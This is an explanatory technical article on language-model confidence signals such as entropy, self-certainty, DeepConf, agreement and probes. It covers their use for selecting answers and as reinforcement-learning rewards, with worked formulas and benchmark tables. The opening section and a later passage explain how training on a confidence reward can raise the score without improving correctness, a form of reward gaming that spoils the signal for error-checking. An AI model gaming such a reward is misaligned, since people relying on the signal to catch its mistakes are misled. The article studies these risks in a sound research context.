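# A Language Model's Internal Confidence as Verifier and Reward, and the Risks of Optimizing It

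## What are a model's internal confidence signals, and how are they measured?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and this probability can be concentrated almost entirely on one token or spread over many. An internal confidence signal is a number that researchers compute from these probabilities, from several of the model's answers to the same question, or from the network's activations. It is meant to show how sure the model is, and so how likely it is to be right.

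Internal confidence signals can be calculated without an answer key, and many take almost no computation. Researchers use them to choose among a model's answers, to stop weak lines of reasoning early and, since 2025, as the only reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce higher-scoring answers. Using a signal as the reward is risky because a signal that tracks correctness before this training may stop tracking it once training pushes the signal up. Anyone using the same signal to catch mistakes could then no longer rely on it. Much depends on which signal is used, because signals that share the name "confidence" can measure quite different things.

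### The next-token distribution

Take a prompt $x$ and the part of the answer already written, $y_{<t}$. For every token $j$ in the vocabulary the network outputs a real number, the logit $\ell_j$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_t(j) = \frac{e^{\ell_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{V} e^{\ell_k}}$$

Here $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. It can also divide every logit by a constant, called the temperature, before the softmax. Temperatures below 1 concentrate the probability on the most likely tokens, and temperatures above 1 spread it out.

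A model has to compute $p_t$ anyway in order to write, so a signal built from it comes nearly free.

### Signals from token probabilities

The plainest signal is the probability of the answer itself. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens the model actually produced gives the sequence probability:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t(y_t)$$

The product shrinks with every token. Ten tokens at probability 0.9 each give 0.35, and a hundred give about 0.00003, though the model was equally sure at each step. Most work therefore takes the logarithm and divides by length, which gives the average log-probability:

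$$\text{AvgLogP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_t(y_t)$$

Both examples now score −0.105. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, is $e^{-\text{AvgLogP}}$, so ranking answers from lowest to highest perplexity gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest average log-probability. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) both list the average log-probability as "trajectory-level entropy". This name can mislead, because the score is computed from a single answer, while the entropy of the model's distribution over answers is the negative log-probability of a whole answer averaged over many sampled answers.

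Average log-probability depends on which token the sampling happened to pick. The other signals in this family look at the distribution and ignore the draw. Token entropy measures how spread out the distribution is:

$$H(p_t) = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_t(j)\log p_t(j)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log V$, when all tokens are equally likely. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. Low entropy means high confidence, so researchers negate it when they need a score that rises with confidence. A cruder measure is the gap between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely tokens, $p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}$. Another is the sum of squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws give the same token.

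Self-certainty comes from Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. It compares the model's distribution with the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token probability $1/V$. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\text{Self-certainty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_t(j)\big)$$

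Self-certainty, $\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t)$, is zero for a uniform distribution and has no upper limit, and higher values count as more confident. Because KL divergence is not symmetric, swapping the two distributions gives a different measure, $\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, U) = \log V - H(p_t)$, which is negative entropy plus a constant.

The reference distribution can also be non-uniform. Kang and colleagues tried one estimated from how often each token appears in a model's answers to the MATH training questions, but they kept the uniform version. When they used each version to pick among 64 answers, the two did about equally well on MATH. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy was 86.35% with the estimated reference and 88.55% with the uniform one.

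The last formula belongs to DeepConf, a method that filters and stops reasoning traces, by Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*. Their token confidence averages over the $k$ most likely tokens only:

$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_t^{(j)}$$

$C_t$ measures confidence through the tokens ranked below the leading one. When the leading token takes nearly all the probability, those tokens get tiny probabilities, and their logarithms raise $C_t$. With $k=1$ the sign would be wrong, because a distribution with a weak favorite would get a high score. The published code requests the top 20 log-probabilities, skips the entry for the sampled token and averages the rest, which makes $C_t$ depend even more on the lower-ranked tokens. Fu and colleagues describe the average of $C_t$ over a trace as "also termed self-certainty", but the two quantities agree (up to the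 constant $\log V$) only when $k$ covers the whole vocabulary.

### A four-token example

It is tempting to treat all of these as rough versions of one quantity. He and colleagues call minimizing entropy "functionally similar" to maximizing divergence from uniform, and Hua, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compare to Correct*, let perplexity, self-certainty or DeepConf's confidence fill the same slot in one formula. The signals do often move together. They can also disagree about which of two distributions is the more confident, and a vocabulary of four tokens is enough to see it:

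$$A = (0.97,\ 0.01,\ 0.01,\ 0.01) \qquad B = (0.5,\ 0.4998,\ 0.0001,\ 0.0001)$$

| Signal | A | B | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy (nats) | 0.17 | 0.70 | A |
| Gap between the top two | 0.96 | 0.0002 | A |
| Sum of squared probabilities | 0.94 | 0.50 | A |
| DeepConf token confidence, k = 2 | 2.32 | 0.69 | A |
| DeepConf token confidence, k = 4 | 3.46 | 4.95 | B |
| Self-certainty | 2.08 | 3.57 | B |

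In A the model has one clear favorite. In B it is split almost evenly between two tokens, which most people would call unsure. Entropy agrees with them, because it weights each token's logarithm by the token's own probability, so the two very unlikely tokens in B contribute about 0.002 nats between them. Self-certainty weights every token by $1/V$ however unlikely it is, and the logarithm of a probability has no floor. The sum for B is

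$$-\tfrac14\,[\,0.693 + 0.693 - 7.824 - 7.824\,] = 3.57$$

and practically all of it comes from the two tokens the model would almost never produce.

If the probabilities of those two tokens fall from 0.0001 to 0.00000001 each and the freed probability goes to the second candidate, the split between the two candidates barely changes. Entropy also hardly moves, but self-certainty rises from 3.57 to 8.17.

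With a real vocabulary the effect is larger, because nearly all tokens are irrelevant at any given point in a text. Self-certainty then mostly measures how little probability the model gives to those irrelevant tokens. That may still be useful. A model that has lost track of the text plausibly gives slightly more probability to odd tokens, while a model choosing between "so" and "thus" in a sound argument has high entropy for a harmless reason. But this is different from measuring how undecided the model is between the leading candidates, and training that rewards self-certainty can raise the score without making the model any less undecided.

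### From tokens to a whole answer, and what a provider reveals

These formulas each score a single token, so the hundreds or thousands of values in an answer still have to be combined. The usual choice is the mean, but Fu and colleagues point out that many confident tokens can hide a short stretch where the reasoning broke down. They therefore average $C_t$ over a sliding window of, for instance, 2,048 tokens, and score the trace by its lowest window, by the mean of its lowest tenth of windows, or by its last 2,048 tokens. Others use the single least confident token. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) compute six summary values per answer, including the highest entropy at any token, the mean entropy of the first 20 tokens, and the lowest probability given to the most likely token at any step.

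A confidence signal can still correlate with answer length after it is divided by length. Kang and colleagues plotted several signals against answer length, using 64 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mathematics benchmark. Longer answers tended to score as more confident on every signal they tried except self-certainty. On a set of competition problems, responses that contained no answer also scored as highly confident by perplexity. These responses often came from the model repeating itself, and repetitive text is easy to predict. The plots cover only one model, so self-certainty may still vary with length in other models.

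Raw values also cannot be compared directly across models. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a correct solution to a shopping problem has a self-certainty of 17.81 and an incorrect one 17.13, while a different model tested by Jin and colleagues starts at 23.8. The value depends on the vocabulary and on the probabilities the model assigns to unlikely tokens, so a self-certainty of 18 has to be judged against the same model's usual scores.

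Anyone with a model's weights can compute all of these signals, but customers of a closed model see less. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, notes that providers often return the probabilities of each chosen token and the top few alternatives, and that users can estimate entropy from those. To account for the probability of the tokens not returned, *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) assigns it all to one artificial "other" token, which likely makes the computed entropy slightly too low. The shortfall is the missing probability times the entropy of its distribution among the hidden tokens. If 2% of the probability is missing and spreads evenly over 100,000 tokens, the estimate is 0.23 nats too low, which is more than the whole entropy of distribution A above. An even spread is the worst case, and the error is usually much smaller. Self-certainty has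 no comparable fix because it gives every token equal weight, including the hidden ones.

### Agreement among samples

A model can assign high probability to every token in an answer and still give a different answer when sampled again. For example, it might write "The treaty dates from 1648" on one attempt and "1658" just as fluently on the next. Agreement signals detect this inconsistency by measuring how often several sampled answers to the same question match. The simplest is the vote share, the fraction of sampled answers that match the most common one. When the final answer is short, such as a number, comparing strings is enough to determine whether answers match.

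Free text needs another step, since "Paris" and "It is Paris" are different strings with one meaning. Semantic entropy handles this by sorting the $N$ sampled answers into clusters with the same meaning and computing entropy over the clusters:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{c} \frac{|c|}{N}\log_2\frac{|c|}{N}$$

According to *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), semantic entropy over five samples ranges from 0 bits, when all five agree, to $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits, when no two agree. If three of the five answers mean 42, one means 17 and one means 9, the vote share is 0.6 and the semantic entropy is 1.37 bits.

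Agreement is closer to what people usually want to know, but measuring it requires generating $N$ full answers instead of one, which takes a lot of compute when reasoning traces are long. It also requires a way to decide whether two answers are the same. This is hard for code because, as Jin and colleagues note, two correct programs can look quite different. Agreement also fails to detect consistent errors. A model with a firm misconception gives the same wrong answer every time and scores as perfectly confident. Token-level signals have the same problem, since a firm misconception also produces peaked distributions.

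### Probes

A third family skips the output and reads the network's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Researchers collect activations $\mathbf{a}$ from many answers, label each case with the property of interest, and fit a small classifier, the probe. The common linear version is a logistic regression:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\!\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\,\frac{\mathbf{a}-\boldsymbol{\mu}}{\mathbf{s}} + b\right)$$

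where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ are the mean and standard deviation of each activation, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ come from fitting, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes the result between 0 and 1. The language model itself stays fixed. Unlike the other signals, a probe needs labeled examples, and what it detects depends on what the labels recorded.

Goel and colleagues wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps each and planted a wrong intermediate result in the conversation, such as a value that was off by one or ten times too large. They fitted probes on five setups of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Given one context with a planted error and one without, a probe gave the corrupted context the higher score more than 98% of the time. Token-probability signals were right at most 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the same probes were no better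 than chance at predicting whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong.

The result is a reason not to treat an internal signal that something is off as a prediction that the answer will be wrong. But these probes were trained on labels for corrupted context, not wrong answers, so their failure to predict wrong answers does not show that the activations lack the information. A probe trained directly on correctness might do better.

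### Confidence stated in words

The signals above are computed rather than written by the model, but one can also prompt the model to state its confidence. The prompt in *ConfTuner* (2025) asks for an answer followed by a line such as "Confidence: 80%". The model can learn to write "90%" for the same reasons it learns any other phrase, so the written figure need not match token entropy or agreement among samples. The distinction between written and computed signals is not entirely sharp, because one can also read the probabilities behind the figure. *ConfTuner* applies a softmax to the logits of only the permitted confidence values, which gives a full distribution over "0%" to "100%" instead of one number.

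Stated confidence can be very coarse. When Goel and colleagues asked their models for a score from 0 to 10, the scores collapsed to the two ends of the scale, and answers at one end were wrong about as often as answers at the other. The models were small and the task was artificial arithmetic, so larger models may well do better. Stated confidence and internal signals are separate measurements, so evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

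### Calibration and discrimination

There are two ways for a confidence signal to be good, and a signal can be good in one and useless in the other.

Calibration is the match between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers: among answers with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its size:

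$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\big|$$

Zero is perfect. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its overall level. The usual summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. (The percentages for the probes above are AUROC values, with "corrupted" and "clean" in place of right and wrong.)

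A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns every answer a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. Its confidence matches its average accuracy but doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigns 0.3 to all its right answers and 0.2 to all its wrong ones has an AUROC of 1 but is very badly calibrated.

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number on a few labeled examples, can correct a model's calibration without making its confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 200 answers: 100 with confidence 0.99, of which 80 are right, and 100 with confidence 0.8, of which 60 are right. The model is overconfident by about 20 points in both groups, and its ECE is 0.195. If we convert each confidence $c$ to its log-odds, $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, divide by a temperature of 3.3 and convert back, the 0.99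 becomes 0.80, the 0.8 becomes 0.60, and the ECE falls to 0.002. The AUROC stays at 0.62 because the scores change but their order doesn't.

Changing the temperature preserves the ranking exactly for a confidence score between 0 and 1. It only mostly preserves the ranking for signals computed from the full next-token distribution, because its effect on the top token's probability depends on the probabilities of the other tokens. For example, the distribution (0.6, 0.4) has a higher top probability than (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15), but at a temperature of 0.5 the top probabilities become 0.69 and 0.82, which reverses the order. Such reversals require distributions with similar top probabilities but quite different shapes, so they usually change AUROC only a little.

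Raw signals, such as entropy in nats or a self-certainty of 17.81, are not probabilities, so their calibration error is undefined until someone maps them onto a scale from 0 to 1. Their discrimination, meaning how well they separate correct answers from incorrect ones, can be measured directly. Claims that a raw signal "works" are nearly always about discrimination.

How good are the signals in practice? Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, collected 347,496 reasoning traces from six open models with roughly 4 to 33 billion parameters. They fitted confidence estimators on 10,000 questions and tested them on other datasets in mathematics, medicine, law, finance and general reasoning. A selection of the averages:

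| What the estimator uses | AUROC (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in words | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Probe on one segment of the reasoning at a time | 0.598 | 0.197 |
| Statistics of token probabilities | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Activations from all segments together | 0.653 | 0.165 |
| Text of the reasoning, read by a separate model | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| The same, with the division into segments added | 0.670 | 0.148 |

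An AUROC of 0.67 means that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one about two times in three, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. The best estimators used only the text, not the model's probabilities or activations, so internal signals showed no advantage over the text on this test. The test was demanding because the estimators had to work on datasets they had never seen. It also left out agreement signals, because sampling many long traces per question would have taken too much compute.

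Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that discrimination and calibration trade off against each other. Their table supports this only weakly, because the estimator with the best ECE has an AUROC within 0.002 of the best, well inside the variation between models. Their tuning provides better evidence. When they selected settings for AUROC alone, calibration often became very poor, so they had to include both measures in the selection score. An estimator can therefore do well on both measures, but optimizing for one doesn't ensure good results on the other.

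A single AUROC can also hide whether confidence separates right from wrong answers to the same question or only separates easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a model gets every attempt at an easy question right with confidence 0.9 and every attempt at a hard question wrong with confidence 0.3. The AUROC pooled over both questions is 1, even though confidence doesn't distinguish between attempts at either question. Such a signal can help decide which questions to pass to a human, but choosing the best of several answers to one question requires discrimination within that question, as does the kind of training where confidence rewards usually appear.

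### Rewards, GRPO and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it produce answers, scoring them, and adjusting its weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model being trained is usually called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the weights. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score, or reward, comes from an outside check, such as a known answer or a suite of tests for a program. The reward is typically 1 if the answer passes and 0 otherwise. RLVR has driven much of the recent progress in mathematical and coding ability, but it requires someone to supply the check.

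Many of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that became popular after the success of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and it scores each answer relative to the others. The result is the answer's advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in answers with a negative advantage. If two of seven answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.58 and each wrong one has −0.63. If all seven are right or all seven are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal.

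Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, write the full objective, which the training maximizes, as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(c_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(c_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

The ratio $c_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the answer was sampled. Clipping removes any incentive to move this ratio more than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the direction the advantage favors, so that no single batch of answers changes the model too much.

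The algorithm doesn't require $r_i$ to come from an outside check. Internal-feedback training (RLIF) uses a confidence signal instead, which in Intuitor, the method of Zhao and colleagues, is self-certainty. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant shift or positive rescaling of the reward, so this simple kind of miscalibration has no effect. Only differences among answers to the same prompt matter, and small differences count as much as large ones. In a group of two answers with self-certainties of 17.81 and 17.13, the advantages are +1 and −1, and they would be the same if the values were 17.81 and 17.80. A pass-or-fail reward gives every answer zero advantage when all are equally good, but two sampled answers hardly ever have identical confidence scores, so a confidence reward almost always favors some answers over others, even when the difference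 is noise.

The last term of the objective is the KL penalty, which uses the same divergence as self-certainty but for a different purpose. It compares the model in training with a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it was at the start, and subtracts more from the objective as the two drift apart. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Zhao and colleagues set it to 0.005 for mathematics, with seven sampled answers per problem, and to 0.01 for code, with 14. Jin and colleagues train with no KL penalty. The penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point, but it carries no information about which answers are correct.

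## How well does confidence pick the best of several answers?

A model that usually gets a question wrong will often get it right at least once in many attempts, and the difficulty is then finding the correct one. A confidence signal can rank the attempts without an answer key or any change to the model. Using the signal to select answers is therefore a fairly direct test of how much information about correctness it carries before any training optimizes it.

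### Voting, weighting and taking the top score

Suppose a model gives $N$ answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ to one question, and a signal gives each a confidence $c_i$. Best-of-N returns the answer with the highest $c_i$ and ignores the rest. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, ignores the confidences and returns the most common answer. Weighted voting uses both: each answer casts a vote of weight $w_i$, and the winner is

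$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$ is 1 if the $i$-th answer is $a$ and 0 otherwise. If every weight is 1, this is majority voting.

Using the raw confidence as the weight changes little when the scores lie close together. The two shopping-problem solutions with self-certainties of 17.81 and 17.13 would get votes within 4% of each other. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, spread the weights out with a softmax over the answers to one question:

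$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{c_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, the more confident solution's vote counts about twice as much as the other's, and at $T = 0.1$ it counts about 900 times as much. A very large $T$ gives majority voting, and a $T$ near zero gives best-of-N. Finding a good value in between requires labeled questions.

Kang and colleagues discard the size of the scores and keep only their order. Their rule adapts the Borda count, an election method that gives points by rank. If an answer ranks $r$-th in confidence, its weight is

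$$v(r) = (N - r + 1)^p$$

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. A model gives six answers to a question whose right answer is 15. Ordered from most to least confident, they are 12, 15, 15, 18, 18, and 18.

| Rule | Votes for 12 | Votes for 15 | Votes for 18 | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (p = 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Borda, p = 1 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Borda, p = 3 | 216 | 189 | 36 | 12 |

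Best-of-N also returns 12, because a single wrong answer happened to score highest. Majority voting fails here because the model's most common answer is wrong.

Weighting votes by confidence can greatly reduce the number of samples needed, even when the weights are imperfect. Taubenfeld and colleagues consider a model that answers a two-choice question correctly 60% of the time. Plain majority voting needs about 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy. If right answers carried twice the weight of wrong ones, fewer than ten would be enough.

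### The self-certainty study

Kang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They sampled 64 responses per question at a temperature of 0.6, formed smaller sets from the first 4, 8, 16 and 32, and dropped responses with no readable answer. They compared signals on LiveBench-Math, a set of mathematics problems released after the model. Selections made by self-certainty kept improving up to 64 samples, while those made by perplexity, entropy and the other signals leveled off or got worse after 16.

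They then compared self-certainty with voting on more benchmarks, including MATH, GSM8K and CRUXEval, where the model predicts the output of short Python programs. The accuracies below are percentages.

| Method | MATH, N = 8 | MATH, N = 64 | GSM8K, N = 8 | GSM8K, N = 64 | CRUXEval, N = 8 | CRUXEval, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First readable answer | 49.08 | 49.09 | 82.08 | 82.08 | 42.93 | 42.93 |
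| Highest self-certainty | 54.63 | 56.70 | 87.32 | 88.90 | 45.38 | 45.83 |
| Majority vote | 58.60 | 63.40 | 89.42 | 90.99 | 47.58 | 50.42 |
| Borda vote, p = 1.2 | 58.86 | 64.10 | 89.51 | 90.95 | 47.93 | 50.85 |

Self-certainty helps identify correct answers. On MATH, choosing the most self-certain of $N = 64$ samples beats taking the first answer by more than seven points. But majority voting with 8 samples beats self-certainty with 64. Nearly all of the Borda rule's advantage over a single answer comes from the voting, and confidence adds only 0.7 points on MATH and nothing on GSM8K.

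These small gains also depend on the exponent $p$. The best $p$ on MATH rose from 0.5 at $N = 8$ to 1.2 at $N = 64$. With $p = 2$, accuracy at $N = 64$ fell to 60.02%, well below that of a plain vote. Kang and colleagues recommend choosing $p$ by grid search, which requires labeled questions, or using 0.3 for up to 16 samples and 1.2 for 32 or more as a rule of thumb.

The pattern held for a model trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, in a single run on medium-difficulty MATH problems. With 64 samples, self-certainty alone reached 84.08%, majority voting 87.62% and the Borda rule 88.06%.

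Code samples usually have no shared final answer to count, so the comparison on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, used universal self-consistency, in which the model reads all the candidates and selects the most consistent one. Self-certainty beat both this method and greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the larger Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. On every benchmark, self-certainty scored far below an oracle that picks a right answer whenever the samples contain one.

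### Newer reasoning models

The October 2026 comparison by Hua and colleagues is kinder to best-of-N. They drew 32 responses per problem from Qwen3 models in reasoning mode and scored them with perplexity, self-certainty and DeepConf's token confidence. These are the accuracies for the 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics (AIME and HMMT), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and programming:

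| Method | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | 61.00 | 35.33 | 59.43 | 93.70 | 46.29 |
| Highest DeepConf confidence | 79.33 | 53.67 | 63.64 | 96.14 | 49.71 |
| Highest self-certainty | 83.67 | 52.67 | 63.47 | 96.54 | 52.38 |
| Majority vote | 81.50 | 55.94 | 63.22 | 93.90 | 44.57 |
| Borda vote with self-certainty | 83.67 | 59.33 | 63.97 | 95.33 | 52.00 |

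Self-certainty does about as well as majority voting on mathematics and science here, and beats it by almost eight points on LiveCodeBench. With the 1.7-billion-parameter version, however, self-certainty got 60.67% on AIME 2024 and majority voting got 69.50%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points and small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

Perplexity trails the other two scores by about 20 points on AIME 2024, a gap too large to attribute to chance. It is the only one of the three that depends solely on the sampled tokens. The other two respond strongly to how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens. Whatever this measures seems useful for selecting answers, though it is not the same as how strongly the model favors one of the likeliest tokens over the others.

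Best-of-N can perform poorly even with a trained score. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) describes a verifier trained to predict whether a reasoning trace is correct. Averaged over tasks, picking the single trace with the highest predicted confidence was more than ten points worse than a weighted majority vote that used the same decoding compute.

Hua and colleagues also examined questions where majority voting failed although at least one sample was right, using perplexity as the confidence score for three mathematics-specialized models on three benchmarks. In 70% to 92% of these failures, samples with the right answer tended to have higher confidence than samples with some wrong answer that had at least as many votes. Perplexity is therefore useful for comparing groups of samples, even though the single most confident sample is a poor choice.

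Their own method uses this by comparing confidences in pairs. For each answer $a$ it computes an advantage between −1 and 1, which is the share of comparisons with samples supporting other answers that $a$ wins, minus the share it loses, with more weight on rivals that have more votes. The final score is

$$\log s_a = \log(\text{votes for } a) + \text{advantage}_a$$

In the six-answer example, the advantages of 12, 15 and 18 are 1, 0.5 and −1. The scores $s_a$ are then 2.72, 3.30 and 1.10, so the method picks 15. Because the advantage is bounded, confidence can change the ratio of two answers' scores by a factor of at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, so a single sample, however confident, cannot beat an answer with eight votes. Across 33 combinations of model and benchmark, the adjustment raised accuracy by about 2% on average over the original voting rules.

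### Code, where votes seldom match

The results least favorable to confidence come from *SCATR* (Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026). They drew 16 responses per problem and ranked them by DeepConf-style confidence, averaged over the whole response, its last 2,048 tokens or its least confident stretches. They also tried the median and variance of the top ten log-probabilities, the gap between the top two tokens, and entropy. In their plots, all of these measures performed close to random selection, and no way of combining the token scores was reliably better than another.

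As an alternative they trained a small ranker. It works in three steps:

1. Run the model on a set of problems with known solutions or test suites, 16 responses each, and mark every response right or wrong.
2. Save the activations of the model's second-to-last layer at the final token of each response, and train a small neural network on them to predict the mark.
3. On a new problem, score the 16 responses with this network and return the highest.

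The ranker is a nonlinear probe with roughly 2 to 7 million parameters, and it needs about 0.2 milliseconds per response. Shyamal and colleagues always trained it on one benchmark and tested it on another from the same domain. The table gives the accuracy of the best confidence score in each setting, of the ranker, and of an oracle that succeeds if any of the 16 programs passes its tests.

| Model | HumanEval: confidence | Ranker | Oracle | KodCode: confidence | Ranker | Oracle |
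|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91.7 | 93.2 | 93.9 | 83.8 | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 31.7 | 35.0 | 73.4 | 27.0 | 33.1 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.1 | 59.3 | 87.4 | 61.3 | 67.1 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 90.0 | 90.4 | 92.7 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 93.7 |

The ranker performs better in every comparison, but it usually closes only a small part of the gap to the oracle. With OLMo-2-7B on HumanEval, at least one of the 16 programs is correct for 73% of problems, and the ranker picks a correct one for 35%. The Qwen3-1.7B results vary by 8 to 12 points between runs, so the ranker's lead with that model is uncertain.

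The ranker also needs enough labels. When Shyamal and colleagues trained the GPT-OSS-20B ranker on a tenth of HumanEval's 164 problems, its accuracy on KodCode dropped to 78.8%, five points below the best confidence score. In mathematics, the ranker was sometimes less accurate than confidence, as on AIME problems with GPT-OSS-20B, where it reached 89.8% against 93.3%. Weighting votes by the ranker's scores was more accurate than taking its top choice in all six mathematics settings.

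Confidence was nearly useless for code in this study but quite useful in the work of Kang and of Hua. One reason may be that Shyamal and colleagues tested scores built from the top ten tokens, not self-certainty over the whole vocabulary. That can't fully explain the difference, because Hua and colleagues got good results on code with DeepConf's top 20. Generation settings probably differed too. On HumanEval with Qwen3-1.7B, the best confidence score reaches 56.1% in one study and 85.1% in the other. The eight-point win over voting on LiveCodeBench may also overstate the benefit of confidence, since voting does little better than a random pick when few programs match. These results suggest that confidence can help to choose between programs, but anyone who wants to rely on it should first compare it with a random pick on their own model and task.

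### Right and wrong answers to the same question

To pick the best of several answers to a question, a model's confidence must be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and good calibration doesn't ensure this. A model that gives a confidence of 0.5 to both a right and a wrong answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose between them.

Calibration can also be very bad without making ranking worse. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence on 100 very hard mathematics problems. The smoothed calibration error was 0.632 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 0.160 for GPT-5. Their AUROCs were 0.715 and 0.706, so Qwen ranked its answers about as well as GPT-5 despite having about four times the calibration error. But these AUROCs pool all the problems, so they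 are weak evidence of how well confidence picks between answers to the same problem.

Taubenfeld and colleagues measured that ability directly. They took 30 responses per question from nine models on four benchmarks and formed every pair of one right and one wrong response to the same question. They then counted how often the right response had the higher confidence; guessing gives 50%. They compared four sources of confidence: a stated yes or no, a stated score from 0 to 100, the length-adjusted sequence probability, and "P(True)", the probability the model gives to "yes" (coded as the token 1) when asked whether its response is correct.

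| Confidence source | Calibration error after temperature scaling | Right answer ranked higher, same question | Sampling saved by weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated yes or no | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated 0–100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Sequence probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The savings are the reduction in samples relative to a plain majority vote of equal accuracy. With P(True), ten weighted samples did as well as 18.6 unweighted ones. The best-calibrated of the four sources was the least useful for voting, whereas the order of the sources by how well they ranked answers to the same question matched their order of usefulness. A yes-or-no score does badly partly because it produces many ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) illustrates the effect of ties when a language model grades other models'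 answers. If the best of four responses has a quality of 0.90 and the grader ties all four at the top, the choice is effectively random and the expected quality is about 0.74.

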